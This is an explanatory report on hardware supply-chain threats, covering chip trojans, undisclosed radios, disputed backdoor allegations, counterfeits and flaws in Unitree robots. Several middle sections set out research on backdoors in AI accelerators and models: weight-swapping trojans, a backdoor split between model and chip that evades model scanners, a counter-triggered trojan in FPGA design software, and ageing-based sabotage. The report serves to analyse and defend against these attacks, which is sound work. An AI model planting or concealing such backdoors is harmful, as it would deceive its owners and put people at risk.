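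Chip designers had hoped to use machine learning to search large designs for suspicious circuits. But the usual practice examples are small and handmade, while a commercial chip can have millions of connections. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted trojan-like patterns in designs of commercial size, and leading detection models missed them. The patterns were harmless stand-ins for real attacks, so the experiment tested only the detectors.

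### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Factories test chips mainly for manufacturing defects. They feed in a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A trojan goes undetected if none of those inputs triggers it, and the chance of that is easy to calculate.

Suppose that each random test input fires the trigger with probability *p*. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one test fires it is therefore

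1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is one in a million, 100,000 tests have only about a 9.5 percent chance of firing the trigger. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes roughly 3/*p* tests, or about 3 million in this case.

A modern machine can run three million tests quickly, so a one-in-a-million trigger would be a poor choice for an attacker. But the attacker can easily make the trigger rarer. If the trigger is one exact pattern of bits, each extra bit doubles the number of tests needed to find it. The times below assume a million random tests a second.

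| Length of the pattern | Chance per test | Tests for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About 1 in a million | 3.1 million | 3 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 hours |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 billion billion | 55 billion billion | 1.8 million years |

A processor has too many possible states to test them all. King and colleagues estimated that even a modest one, counting its small built-in memories, has at least 2^655,872 internal states, a number almost 200,000 digits long.

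Saravanan and colleagues ran up to 100,000 random inputs through each of their infected designs, and no trigger fired. By the same formula, 100,000 such tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only triggers that fire more often than about once in 33,000 tests. A buyer can conclude no more than that about hidden triggers when a supplier reports "100,000 tests passed."

Real testing differs from the formula in ways that help both testers and attackers. Engineers can work out which signals in a design seldom change and write tests that force them to, which finds some rare triggers far sooner than random inputs would. But those tests are based on the design the engineers believe they have, so they may miss changes the engineers don't know about. A trigger that counts hours of use will not fire in a short test, whatever the inputs.

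A tester who fires the trigger must also notice the result. Yang and colleagues observe that most programs run the same way with or without administrator rights, so a chip could pass a test that set off A2. If only one firing in ten caused a visible error, the number of tests needed would rise from 3 million to 30 million.

A very rare trigger is also a problem for the attacker, who has to make it happen in the field. On a connected server, the attacker can do this with a network message. A drone with no outside connection would need a different kind of trigger, perhaps a counter, a date, a temperature or something in view of its camera.

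### Extra parts on the circuit board

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a foundry inserting a trojan into a commercial chip. That is limited reassurance, because a good trojan would be very hard to find, as the calculation above shows. The lack of confirmed cases may also be because altering a chip is slow and expensive, and an attacker can often get the same access with altered firmware or a stolen password.

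Adding a part to a finished machine is much easier, and spies have done it while equipment was being delivered. King and colleagues cite the typewriters that Soviet agents intercepted on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and altered to copy whatever the staff typed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, included photographs of agency staff opening an intercepted box of Cisco network equipment to install an implant.

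The recent cases involve radios. A cellular radio on a circuit board gives the machine its own connection to the outside, which a firewall on the owner's network cannot block. Few buyers open the case, but anyone who does can compare the board with the parts list, so such a radio is far easier to find than a trojan in a chip.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. The experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Switching off many inverters at once could destabilise a power grid.

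The account came from two unnamed people who would not identify the manufacturers, so no manufacturer could respond about a particular product. Reuters could not establish how many units the experts had examined. The public has seen no model numbers, photographs or recorded traffic, so no outside engineer can repeat the examination. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what they called a distortion of China's infrastructure achievements. The US Energy Department said that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them.

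The radios could have been an undisclosed service channel for the supplier to monitor equipment at sites with poor internet access. Or a manufacturer could have bought a standard communications board and never used the radios on it. Neither explanation would excuse leaving the radios out of the documents, and neither can be checked without the devices.

An inverter can be controlled remotely without hidden parts. In a commercial dispute in November 2024 between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark, inverters in the United States and elsewhere were switched off from abroad through their ordinary connections. When the FCC added foreign-made inverters to its list of unacceptable security risks in July 2026, the reasons it quoted also concerned remote connections in general.

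The evidence about port cranes is better. In 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of an inquiry into cranes made by ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company that supplies most of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports. Investigators found cellular modems on cranes and, in one case, in a port's server room. Some were connected to working parts of the cranes. The committees said that certain ports had not asked for the modems and that the contracts did not include them.

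ZPMC replied that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port. Remote monitoring is common in heavy machinery because it lets a manufacturer spot a worn motor and send a mechanic before it fails. The committees accepted that the modems might be used for diagnostics but warned that they could also bypass a port's firewall. The committees published no evidence that anyone had used a modem to spy on a port or interfere with a crane.

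### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known and most disputed claim about a hidden part. It reported that agents of the Chinese military had arranged for subcontractors to add chips as small as a grain of rice to Supermicro server boards. According to the article, the chips could reach a server's management controller and open the machine to outsiders. The article cited 17 unnamed sources and said that almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received such boards.

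Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail, and Apple added that it was not under a gag order. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm, Nardello & Co., which tested current and older boards and reported in December 2018 that it had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in 2021 published a longer article citing further sources. Supermicro rejected that article too.

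The attack is technically possible. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a chip costing about two dollars onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to gain control of the device. The management controller would be a sensible target because of its power over the rest of the server. But neither point is evidence that anyone did this to Supermicro.

If the story is true, tampered boards at almost 30 companies should have left specimens that an engineer could photograph, X-ray and compare with clean ones. Nobody has publicly produced one in the eight years since. A government might have kept the boards secret, so the lack of a specimen doesn't disprove the report, but it is a good reason not to rely on it. The firmware flaws that Binarly found on Supermicro boards are much better documented, and exploiting them requires no secret chip or hostile factory.

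### Nvidia's H20 and location checks

China has made a similar accusation against an American company. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI accelerator, to be weak enough to sell to China under US export rules. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

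Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches either, and argued that building one in would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

The regulator published no chip analysis, no code and no recorded traffic. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, since it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese accelerators. Nvidia had at least as strong a reason to deny the charge, and customers could not confirm the denial by ordinary testing. The accusation remains unproven, with less public detail behind it than the Supermicro story.

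In May 2025, U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported high-end AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The bill is meant to catch smuggling by buyers in permitted countries who pass the chips on to forbidden ones. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The reply carries a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but nobody can make it seem nearer without copying the secret that produces the signature.

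A location check reports where a chip is but does not let anyone control it, and it is not a backdoor if the maker discloses it. It becomes a kill switch if the chip is designed to shut down when the check fails, and a customer in Beijing has reason to worry that a later law or firmware update could add that step. The proposals therefore make the Chinese concern about future chips reasonable, but they are not evidence about the H20, which Nvidia designed before Cotton introduced his bill.

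Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. That December, Nvidia said it had developed location software that data-centre operators could choose to install, beginning with its Blackwell chips. The software estimates a chip's position partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia described it as a tool for customers to monitor their own equipment and said it could not shut a chip down.

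## How tampered hardware lowers reliability or changes an AI's decisions

Most hardware trojans that researchers have built give an intruder access to a computer. One inside an AI accelerator can do harm even if nobody gains access, because the machine acts on whatever the accelerator calculates.

### From multiplication to a decision

An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers it learned during training. To judge a camera image, an accelerator multiplies numbers from the image by weights, adds up the products and passes the totals to the model's next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a common hardware layout, found in Google's TPU chips,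 that does this work with a grid of small units. Each unit multiplies a pair of numbers and adds the result to a running total.

Suppose a robot's model calculates the score for "person" by adding three products of an input and a weight, 3 × 0.5, 1 × −1 and 2 × 2. The total is 4.5, which is higher than the 4.1 for "tree". If a fault changes the last weight from 2 to 1.9, the score for "person" drops to 4.3 and is still the higher of the two. If the fault changes that weight to 0, the score drops to 0.5 and the robot treats a person as a tree. The accelerator reports no error in either case, because it has no correct total to compare with the result.

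The effect of a fault on a number depends on which of its bits the fault changes. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the scale and 23 hold the digits. Changing the last digit bit of 0.5 alters it by less than a ten-millionth, while changing the top scale bit turns it into a number 39 digits long.

Faults in real circuits often do more than change a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulations of faults in a GPU's logic gates, which ran for more than three million simulator hours. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped several. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or a code meaning "not a number". The errors also recurred at regular intervals across the GPU's parallel calculations, so one bad gate could spoil many numbers in the same way.

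A model can tolerate many random errors because most of them don't change which score is highest, but an attacker can choose to alter the few numbers that would change it.

### Swapping weights inside the accelerator

A buyer can hash a model file to confirm that nobody has changed it. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack that this check misses. The attack replaces some of the weights as they enter the accelerator, so the chip runs a different model while the file stays unchanged.

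Accelerator makers rarely know which models their customers will run, so the team split the attack into two steps. First, someone adds an inactive trojan to the accelerator during design or manufacture. After the sale, someone with access to the device copies its model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements into the trojan. In a car, that could happen through a remote update or at a routine service. The two people need not know much about each other's work, and the second can choose which cars to attack.

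The team added such a trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran the design on a reconfigurable FPGA chip, with a model that read German traffic signs. They prepared the attack without the model's training data, using 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken around their city.

With 30 weights replaced, the system classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign in 78 percent of tests where a pattern covered 6.25 percent of the image. It classified ordinary signs correctly about 94 percent of the time, the same as the untampered model on that chip. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down.

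The attack was harder after the team compressed the model to fit the accelerator. Before compression, changing seven weights gave a success rate of 90 percent. After compression, changing even 100 weights gave only about 83 percent.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same model in ordinary software and comparing its answers with the accelerator's. The comparison would expose the attack only if the test images included the pattern.

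### Splitting a backdoor between model and chip

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. They altered one to three of the model's neurons, the units that each calculate one weighted sum, to produce unusually large values when a square of 3 × 3 pixels appears in the image. With this change alone, the model still names the image correctly. In the chip, a small circuit monitors a few bits of those neurons' output. When the large values appear, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer until it is the highest.

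The attack assumes that a customer orders a custom chip for a small device and gives the model to the chip's manufacturer, who is the attacker, to install. The customer may have downloaded a model that the manufacturer had already altered and posted in a public library. If the customer trained the model in-house, the manufacturer alters it during installation.

The team tested three network designs on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of photographs. Without the tampered hardware, the square led to the attacker's answer in at most 0.6 percent of images. With the tampered hardware, the versions that altered one neuron produced that answer every time, and the version that altered three did so in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

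Two scanners that search models for backdoors found nothing, and two methods that look inside a running model for signs of a trigger did about as well as guessing. Those two methods caught at least four in five trigger images when the team tested an older, software-only backdoor, so splitting the backdoor between software and hardware clearly helped to hide it. But the team ran all these checks on the model without the tampered chip.

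Amgain and colleagues also tried two methods that examine only the complete system's inputs and outputs, and both failed. That result is less impressive because both methods did almost as badly against the older backdoor.

The claim that nobody could detect the hardware half is even weaker, because Amgain and colleagues did not try any hardware detection method. They argue that normal variation between chips would mask the extra area and power the added circuits need. Design software estimated that the circuits would take up at most 0.10 percent of the accelerator's area. They would raise power use by up to 3.4 percent in the smallest accelerator and by almost nothing in the larger ones.

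Hardware also gives the attacker a wider choice of triggers. In one experiment, the chip's trojan activated only when two squares appeared together. The team suggests that a counter could keep the trojan inactive until a vehicle had driven a certain distance, which would make the failure look like ordinary wear.

### Adding a trojan through the design software

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, built and tested a counter-based trojan that targets FINN, an open-source program that turns a compressed AI model into a circuit for an FPGA. They assumed that a dishonest developer or an intruder controls part of FINN on the customer's computer. This attacker needs neither the model nor its training data. When the customer generates a circuit, the altered program adds a counter and extra logic to the last layer, which outputs the scores.

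The counter adds one for each image. In the team's tests, the trojan activated at the fifth image and then either stayed on or activated again at every fifth image. It could raise or lower one answer's score, or swap the scores of two answers.

FINN's own check compares the circuit's output with the correct output, but it uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five.

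The team ran the finished circuits on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. The most severe version of the trojan made the model give the same answer to every image after the fourth. Accuracy fell from 92.96 to 10.12 percent on handwritten digits and from 84.19 to 10.00 percent on photographs. Both tests had ten possible answers, so a model that always gives the same one is right about a tenth of the time. The mildest version lowered accuracy on photographs by only 0.90 percentage points. The trojan hardly changed the circuits' speed, but it increased their use of one kind of circuit element by up to 7.5 percent.

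An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would have revealed the drop to 10 percent immediately, so the experiment exposes a gap in FINN's built-in check more than in testing generally. According to the paper, an attacker could set a higher count. This would be easy, and at 30 images a second, a count of 100 million would take about 39 days to reach, which is longer than most acceptance tests.

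### Making the chip wear out early

Heidary and Joardar's attack changes the order of some wires without adding a circuit, and the chip does correct arithmetic until it has aged.

Multipliers contain many full adders, tiny circuits that each add three bits. An attacker can swap an adder's input wires without changing the sum, so the adder will still pass every arithmetic test. The swap changes how long each transistor spends under electrical stress. One type of transistor gradually wears while it is switched on, which raises the voltage it needs to switch and slows its response. By choosing the order of the inputs, the attacker concentrates the wear on a few transistors.

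An accelerator reads each result at a fixed tick of its clock, whether or not the multiplier has finished. Manufacturers leave some spare time between ticks because all chips slow down with age. The rewired multipliers eventually use up that spare time, and the accelerator starts to read unfinished results.

The attacker could be a foundry or a company that sells ready-made circuit blocks. The chip's designer is honest and tests the finished chips before selling them, but these tests miss the slowdown because it has not yet begun in new chips.

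Heidary and Joardar simulated rewiring every adder on the slowest route through an 8-bit multiplier built with a 22-nanometre manufacturing process. After four simulated years, the rewiring had added 29 percent to the delay in one common multiplier design and 48 percent in another, on top of normal ageing.

They then assumed that the manufacturer had left enough spare time for four years of normal ageing in the first design. After four years, 3 percent of possible multiplications took too long. When they rewired the whole multiplier, 16 percent did. An image-recognition model lost 40 percentage points of accuracy in the first case and 55 in the second. A language model lost only about 15 points with the whole multiplier rewired, possibly because its task had just two answers. In every case, accuracy held steady until the spare time ran out.

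No one has measured the effect on a manufactured chip. The result also depends on a constant clock speed throughout the chip's life. A system that slowed its clock as the chip aged would make fewer errors.

Running time matters even more, because the simulated wear depends on how long the transistors are under stress. Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours, which a drone flying 200 hours a year would take 175 years to reach. The attack is therefore a more plausible threat to a data centre or a surveillance system that runs constantly than to a machine that is switched off most of the time.

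### How close these attacks are to a real weapon or robot

| Work | What the attacker needs | What the team tested | Largest effect | Added hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | A role in designing or making the chip, then access to the device and its model | One traffic-sign model on an FPGA | 78% of marked stop signs misread at the chosen setting | 0.24% of the circuit |
| Amgain and colleagues | Control of both the chip's manufacture and the model's installation | Image models, with the hardware cost estimated by design software | 100% of marked images misread | Up to 0.10% of area and 3.4% of power |
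| Ahmed and colleagues | Control of part of the circuit-generating program | Two image models on an FPGA | Accuracy cut from 93% to 10% | Up to 7.5% more of one circuit element |
| Heidary and Joardar | A role at the foundry or at a seller of circuit blocks | Image, chemistry and language models in simulation | Accuracy loss of up to 64% after four years | None |

The image tests used still pictures, many of them very small. A robot normally tracks an object through many video frames and may compare the camera's view with lidar. If a trojan spoiled one frame in five, the tracking software might ignore the bad frames, but it could do little about a fault that affected every frame.

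The hardware in these studies also differs from that in many commercial robots. The AI computer in the Go2 robot dog, for example, uses an Nvidia GPU. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from their attack, and the two trojans that ran on real boards were in FPGAs. Military electronics often contain FPGAs, so those results may apply more to a missile or a radar than to a robot dog. Heidary and Joardar expect their rewiring to work in GPUs but did not test this.

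The two attacks triggered by a marking in the camera's view depend on knowing the model. A major software update could remove the weights or neurons the trojan targets. Warnecke and colleagues found that their replacement weights usually kept working after light retraining. However, their trojan activates only for the original model, and they would have to loosen that rule for it to survive an update. The counter and the early-wear attack don't require knowledge of the model, but the attacker can't control what is in the camera's view when the machine fails.

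An attacker would have little reason to tamper with the accelerator in a robot whose firmware is as unprotected as the Go2's, because changing the AI software would be far simpler. Tampering with hardware makes more sense against a weapon whose owner controls the firmware and checks every model file, because it is one of the few ways to get around those checks.

Warnecke and colleagues concede that their attacker needs significant capabilities, but think a state or a multinational company would have them. That seems right for a state with influence over a chip supplier, although the state would still need to know which chips were going into which weapon. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely seen. They cite a backdoor that researchers reported in a military-grade chip in 2012, but that backdoor gave access to the chip and did not involve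 an AI's decisions.

### Honest chips also make silent errors

When a machine's accuracy falls, sabotage is one of the less likely causes. Some chips that nobody has tampered with give wrong answers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case in which rows went missing from a database. Engineers traced the loss to a processor that miscalculated when software decompressed files. According to the company's research paper on the case, one core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of 156, but got the 52nd power right. When the result was zero, the software treated the file as empty and skipped it. An outside observer could easily have mistaken such a selective fault for a trojan with a rare trigger.

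These faults are common enough to matter in a large fleet. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate of errors from cosmic rays. Whether a fault shows up depends on the data, temperature, voltage, clock speed and the chip's age. Some devices start to fail Meta's tests only after months of use. Heidary and Joardar's rewired chips would behave in much the same way.

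*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports Google's measurements of how often chips known to be defective produce wrong outputs. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for processors and 916,000 for AI accelerators, which is about one every 45 days of checked running for the accelerators. Google obtained the accelerator figure by adding checks to thousands of real training jobs, covering 1 percent of their running time. It also found that the same defective processors produced errors repeatedly, whereas cosmic rays strike more or less at random.

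How many defective chips a company finds depends on how it tests them. Meta (2022) reported that short tests run alongside normal work found 70 percent of its faults within 15 days, but finding the other 30 percent required taking machines out of service for longer tests. In May 2026, researchers at Stanford and Google published ITHICA, a method that checks a program's individual instructions as the program runs. In trials on more than 3,000 servers, it found 39 percent more defective machines than the test programs' own checks did, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs (Stanford, Google)*. Even a buyer with Google's resources can therefore mistake a defective chip for a healthy one.

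An attacker's change might be easier to recognise if it appeared in many chips. If one chip in a thousand has an accidental fault of this kind, a buyer of 20 drones has about a 2 percent chance of getting even one faulty chip. If ten of the 20 drones began to misjudge images after similar hours of use, the likely cause would be something they shared.

Failures with a shared cause can still be accidental. In 2024, Intel admitted that many of its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors were becoming unstable. It traced the fault to a circuit that aged too quickly under high voltage and temperature, changed the processors' low-level code to reduce the stress, and extended the warranty by two years. Nobody has produced evidence of sabotage, but an owner who saw only the failures could not have distinguished Intel's mistake from a deliberate attack meant to wear out the processors early.

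### Counterfeit and recycled parts

Fraud also causes parts to fail early. Dealers take used chips from scrapped electronics, clean and relabel them, and sell them as new. A recycled chip may work perfectly when delivered, but it has already used up part of its life, and heat and rough handling during removal can damage it further. Other counterfeits are cheap versions relabelled as expensive ones, such as a chip made for office temperatures but sold as fit for an aircraft.

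The US Senate Armed Services Committee published the broadest evidence in May 2012. It counted about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the American military supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The contractor L-3 discovered one problem in 2010, when the failure rate of a memory chip in its aircraft displays rose from 8.5 to 27 percent. The chips came from a dealer in Shenzhen, and L-3 had already installed some of them in military cargo planes.

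The committee also described suspect transistors in the night-vision system of the Navy's SH-60B helicopter. If they had failed, the crew could not have used its Hellfire missiles. Replacing suspect memory chips in the mission computers of an American missile-defence system cost almost $2.7 million. The same year, undercover buyers from GAO, the congressional auditor, ordered 16 military-grade parts online and received no legitimate ones.

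Those figures are old, but the trade in counterfeit hardware continues. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong had altered older or cheaper devices, some of them used, to look like new Cisco products. The US Justice Department said that the devices often failed or malfunctioned, and that some had reached military systems, including ones that supported fighter jets. Aksoy's companies took in more than $100 million, so profit is enough to explain the crime without foreign espionage.

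An intelligence service could deliver tampered chips through the dealers who sell counterfeits, and a buyer who found one might mistake it for ordinary fraud. But profit explains most counterfeits. A used chip with a false label is evidence that someone cheated the buyer, but to show that someone also wanted the machine to fail, an investigator would have to find a change that served no commercial purpose.

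### How many trials it takes to notice a small decline

An owner has to notice that a machine has become less reliable before investigating why. Suppose a drone used to identify its target correctly in 95 percent of trials, and its owner suspects the rate is now 93 percent. Results vary a little between sets of trials even when the drone hasn't changed, so the owner needs enough trials to tell a real decline from chance.

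Statisticians usually set two limits. If nothing has changed, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time. If the decline is real, the test should detect it at least 80 percent of the time. The number of trials needed in each group, one before the suspected change and one after, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

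Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent limits. With rates of 0.95 and 0.93, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1126 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 trials in each group. The total is large because the formula divides by the square of a small difference, so halving the difference would make the number of trials roughly four times as large.

A buyer who flew each of ten drones five times a day would need 44 days for the first group and another 44 for the second. If each trial used up a missile, the test would not be feasible.

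The same buyer might manage 50 trials in each group. That would give only about a 7 percent chance of detecting the drop from 95 to 93 percent, barely more than the chance of a false alarm. The success rate would have to fall to about 76 percent for the buyer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with that many trials. The problem with L-3's display chips was much bigger than a two-point drop, and testing about 63 units in each group would have been enough to confirm it.

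Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each trial were independent. Fifty flights by the same ten drones share the same few chips, and probably the same operators and weather. A dirty lens or a software update between the two groups could also cause a two-point drop. An attacker who wanted to weaken a small fleet unnoticed would therefore do better to cause a slight decline than a dramatic failure, although a two-point decline may be of little use to them. The bigger danger is a hidden function that does almost nothing in trials and then makes the whole fleet fail at once.

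A buyer with direct access to the AI computer can check it much better by rerunning saved images than by counting successful flights. The buyer can save a large set of camera images and the scores the computer gave them on delivery, then run the same images again every few months. The small board in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment processed 1,995 photographs a second, so 2,200 images would take just over a second. Chance also affects the results much less, because the images are identical each time. If the software is unchanged and always does its arithmetic in the same order, a healthy chip should give the same scores, and even one difference that recurs is worth investigating.

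Replaying saved images would be a good way to catch the early-wear attack once the errors had begun. It would miss a trojan triggered by a marking unless the marking was in those images, and it would miss one triggered by a counter that had not yet reached its set number. A difference in the scores also would not reveal the cause. Finding the cause would require opening the chip and comparing its wiring with the original design, and few buyers would pay for that when the most likely explanation is an ordinary defect.

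## Remote access points in robots, drones and cameras

A tampered accelerator can make a machine fail without any outside connection, but most commercial robots, drones and cameras have one, usually added by the maker for ordinary reasons. This connection is a remote access point, which is any channel through which someone outside can read from a device or command it, whether or not the manual mentions it.

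### How commands get past a firewall

The firewall on a home or office network normally blocks messages from the internet that nobody inside asked for, so an outsider cannot simply contact a robot behind it. But the firewall does let machines on the network open connections to the outside, since nobody could browse the web otherwise. A remote access service relies on this:

1. When the device starts, it opens a connection to a server whose address is stored in its software.
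2. The firewall records the connection and lets replies from that server back in.
3. The device sends a heartbeat signal every few seconds or minutes, which stops the firewall from closing an idle connection.
4. Someone with access to the server sends a command, which reaches the device as a reply.

Two of the hidden programs in ZBT's routers worked this way. An owner could set the firewall to block outgoing connections as well, although this would not stop a hidden cellular radio. Few owners do this, because they would have to list every server that each device legitimately needs.

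Many makers use a message broker, a server that passes messages between devices and apps. Each device posts messages under a named topic and receives messages from the topics it subscribes to. Others use a tunnel, which lets a distant computer exchange any kind of traffic with the device as if the two were on the same network. Some tunnels run directly between the two ends. To set these up, a server gives each end the other's address, and both send a message out, so each firewall treats the incoming message as a reply.

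| Ordinary use | What the maker can do | What someone else with the same access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Install new code | Install altered code |
| Technical support | Read logs and run commands | Copy files or take over the device |
| Fleet management | See where each machine is and send it instructions | Track or command many machines at once |
| Remote viewing and control | Pass video to the owner's phone and commands back | Watch, listen or steer |

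Remote access services become dangerous when the owner does not know about them, when the server does not check which users may control which devices, or when someone steals the manufacturer's key, which often gives access to every machine of that model.

Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading a device's traffic, but it also hides the contents from the device's owner. Someone monitoring the network can see when the device connects, to which address and how much it sends, but they usually need access to the device's internals to learn what it is sending.

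### The cloud tunnel in the Unitree Go1

Unitree released the Go1, a robot dog that predates the Go2, in 2021. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a tunnel in it while tinkering with their own robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

AHA!, a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, made the formal disclosure. Its *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) explains that one of the Go1 robot's computers started a program named CloudSail at every boot. CloudSail is a commercial service for controlling equipment that is otherwise hard to reach, and anyone with a valid key could use it to open a tunnel to a Go1. The documents supplied with the robot did not mention the tunnel, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

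Someone with access could see where a robot was and watch its camera without logging in. Full control also required the password to the robot's computer, but every Go1 came with the same weak default. An intruder could then use the robot to reach other machines on the owner's network.

CyberInsider reports that the researchers saw 1,919 Go1s on the tunnel service. Most were in China, but some were at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. Unitree said that very few robots were online. Both statements could be true if many robots had registered with the service once and then stayed offline.

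The researchers had told Unitree of their suspicions on Twitter in December 2023. They published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. Unitree cancelled the key within days and says it shut down the whole service on 29 March. AHA! still advises owners to disable the program on the robot, because the tunnel would work again if Unitree issued another valid key.

Unitree called the problem a vulnerability in its reply, which TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* prints in full. It said hackers had illegally obtained a key held by the cloud company behind the tunnel, and that the service existed so customers could control their robots remotely. Unitree argued that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It said that anyone could log in with the default password and see the tunnel's files, and that a service agreement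 on its website described the risks.

The argument that the tunnel wasn't concealed is weak, because an owner who has never heard of a tunnel has no reason to search the robot's files for one or look up its terms of service. There is a better case that it wasn't malicious, since the program ran under its own name, unlike the disguised one in ZBT's routers, and remote control is a plausible use for it. SecurityWeek also notes that CloudSail is normally a legitimate tool for managing devices.

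The tunnel is therefore best described as an undisclosed service channel. Unitree installed it on purpose, but calling it a backdoor would also require showing that the company deliberately left out the camera login. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree meant to spy or had just done "sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security, but the published findings do not support his claim about intent.

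### UniPwn, a flaw that can spread between robots

Unitree said its later robots never used the tunnel. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a different way into those robots, which they named UniPwn. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) also credits Konstantin Severov with the discovery and lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

When an owner sets up one of these robots, a phone sends it the Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth. The messages are encrypted with the shared key that Huang and colleagues also found in the Go2, so anyone who has the key can pose as the owner. The robot then passes the network name and password to a program that has full administrator rights and does not check whether they contain commands. An attacker can therefore send a command in place of a network name, and the robot will run it.

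A firewall can't block the attack, because the attacker connects to the robot over Bluetooth from a short distance away. A hijacked robot could also automatically find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way. AHA! describes a scenario in which an attacker seizes a robot sent to a bomb or a hostage situation and walks it towards others. The researchers' published example only restarts a robot. They said the attack could spread between robots but did not report that it had.

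AHA! said that every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware had the flaw. It gave no total, but Unitree's sales suggest that at least thousands of robots were affected. Nottinghamshire police in England were testing a Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no answer (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

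The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company said a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked the recent updates on 7 October and found they did not remove the flaw. In February 2026 Unitree had another problem, a weakness that, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), lets outsiders alter firmware updates for apparently all its current robots.

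UniPwn is a vulnerability in a set-up feature that has an obvious purpose, and it lets in anyone nearby who has the published key. Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such flaws on purpose or through careless development, and said both answers were equally bad. That is a fair point for an owner deciding whether to keep the robot. But the company's slow response is evidence of neglect, and nothing published shows that anyone planted the flaw. According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*, reporting on the US decision to restrict new foreign-made robots has mentioned both UniPwn and the Go1 tunnel.

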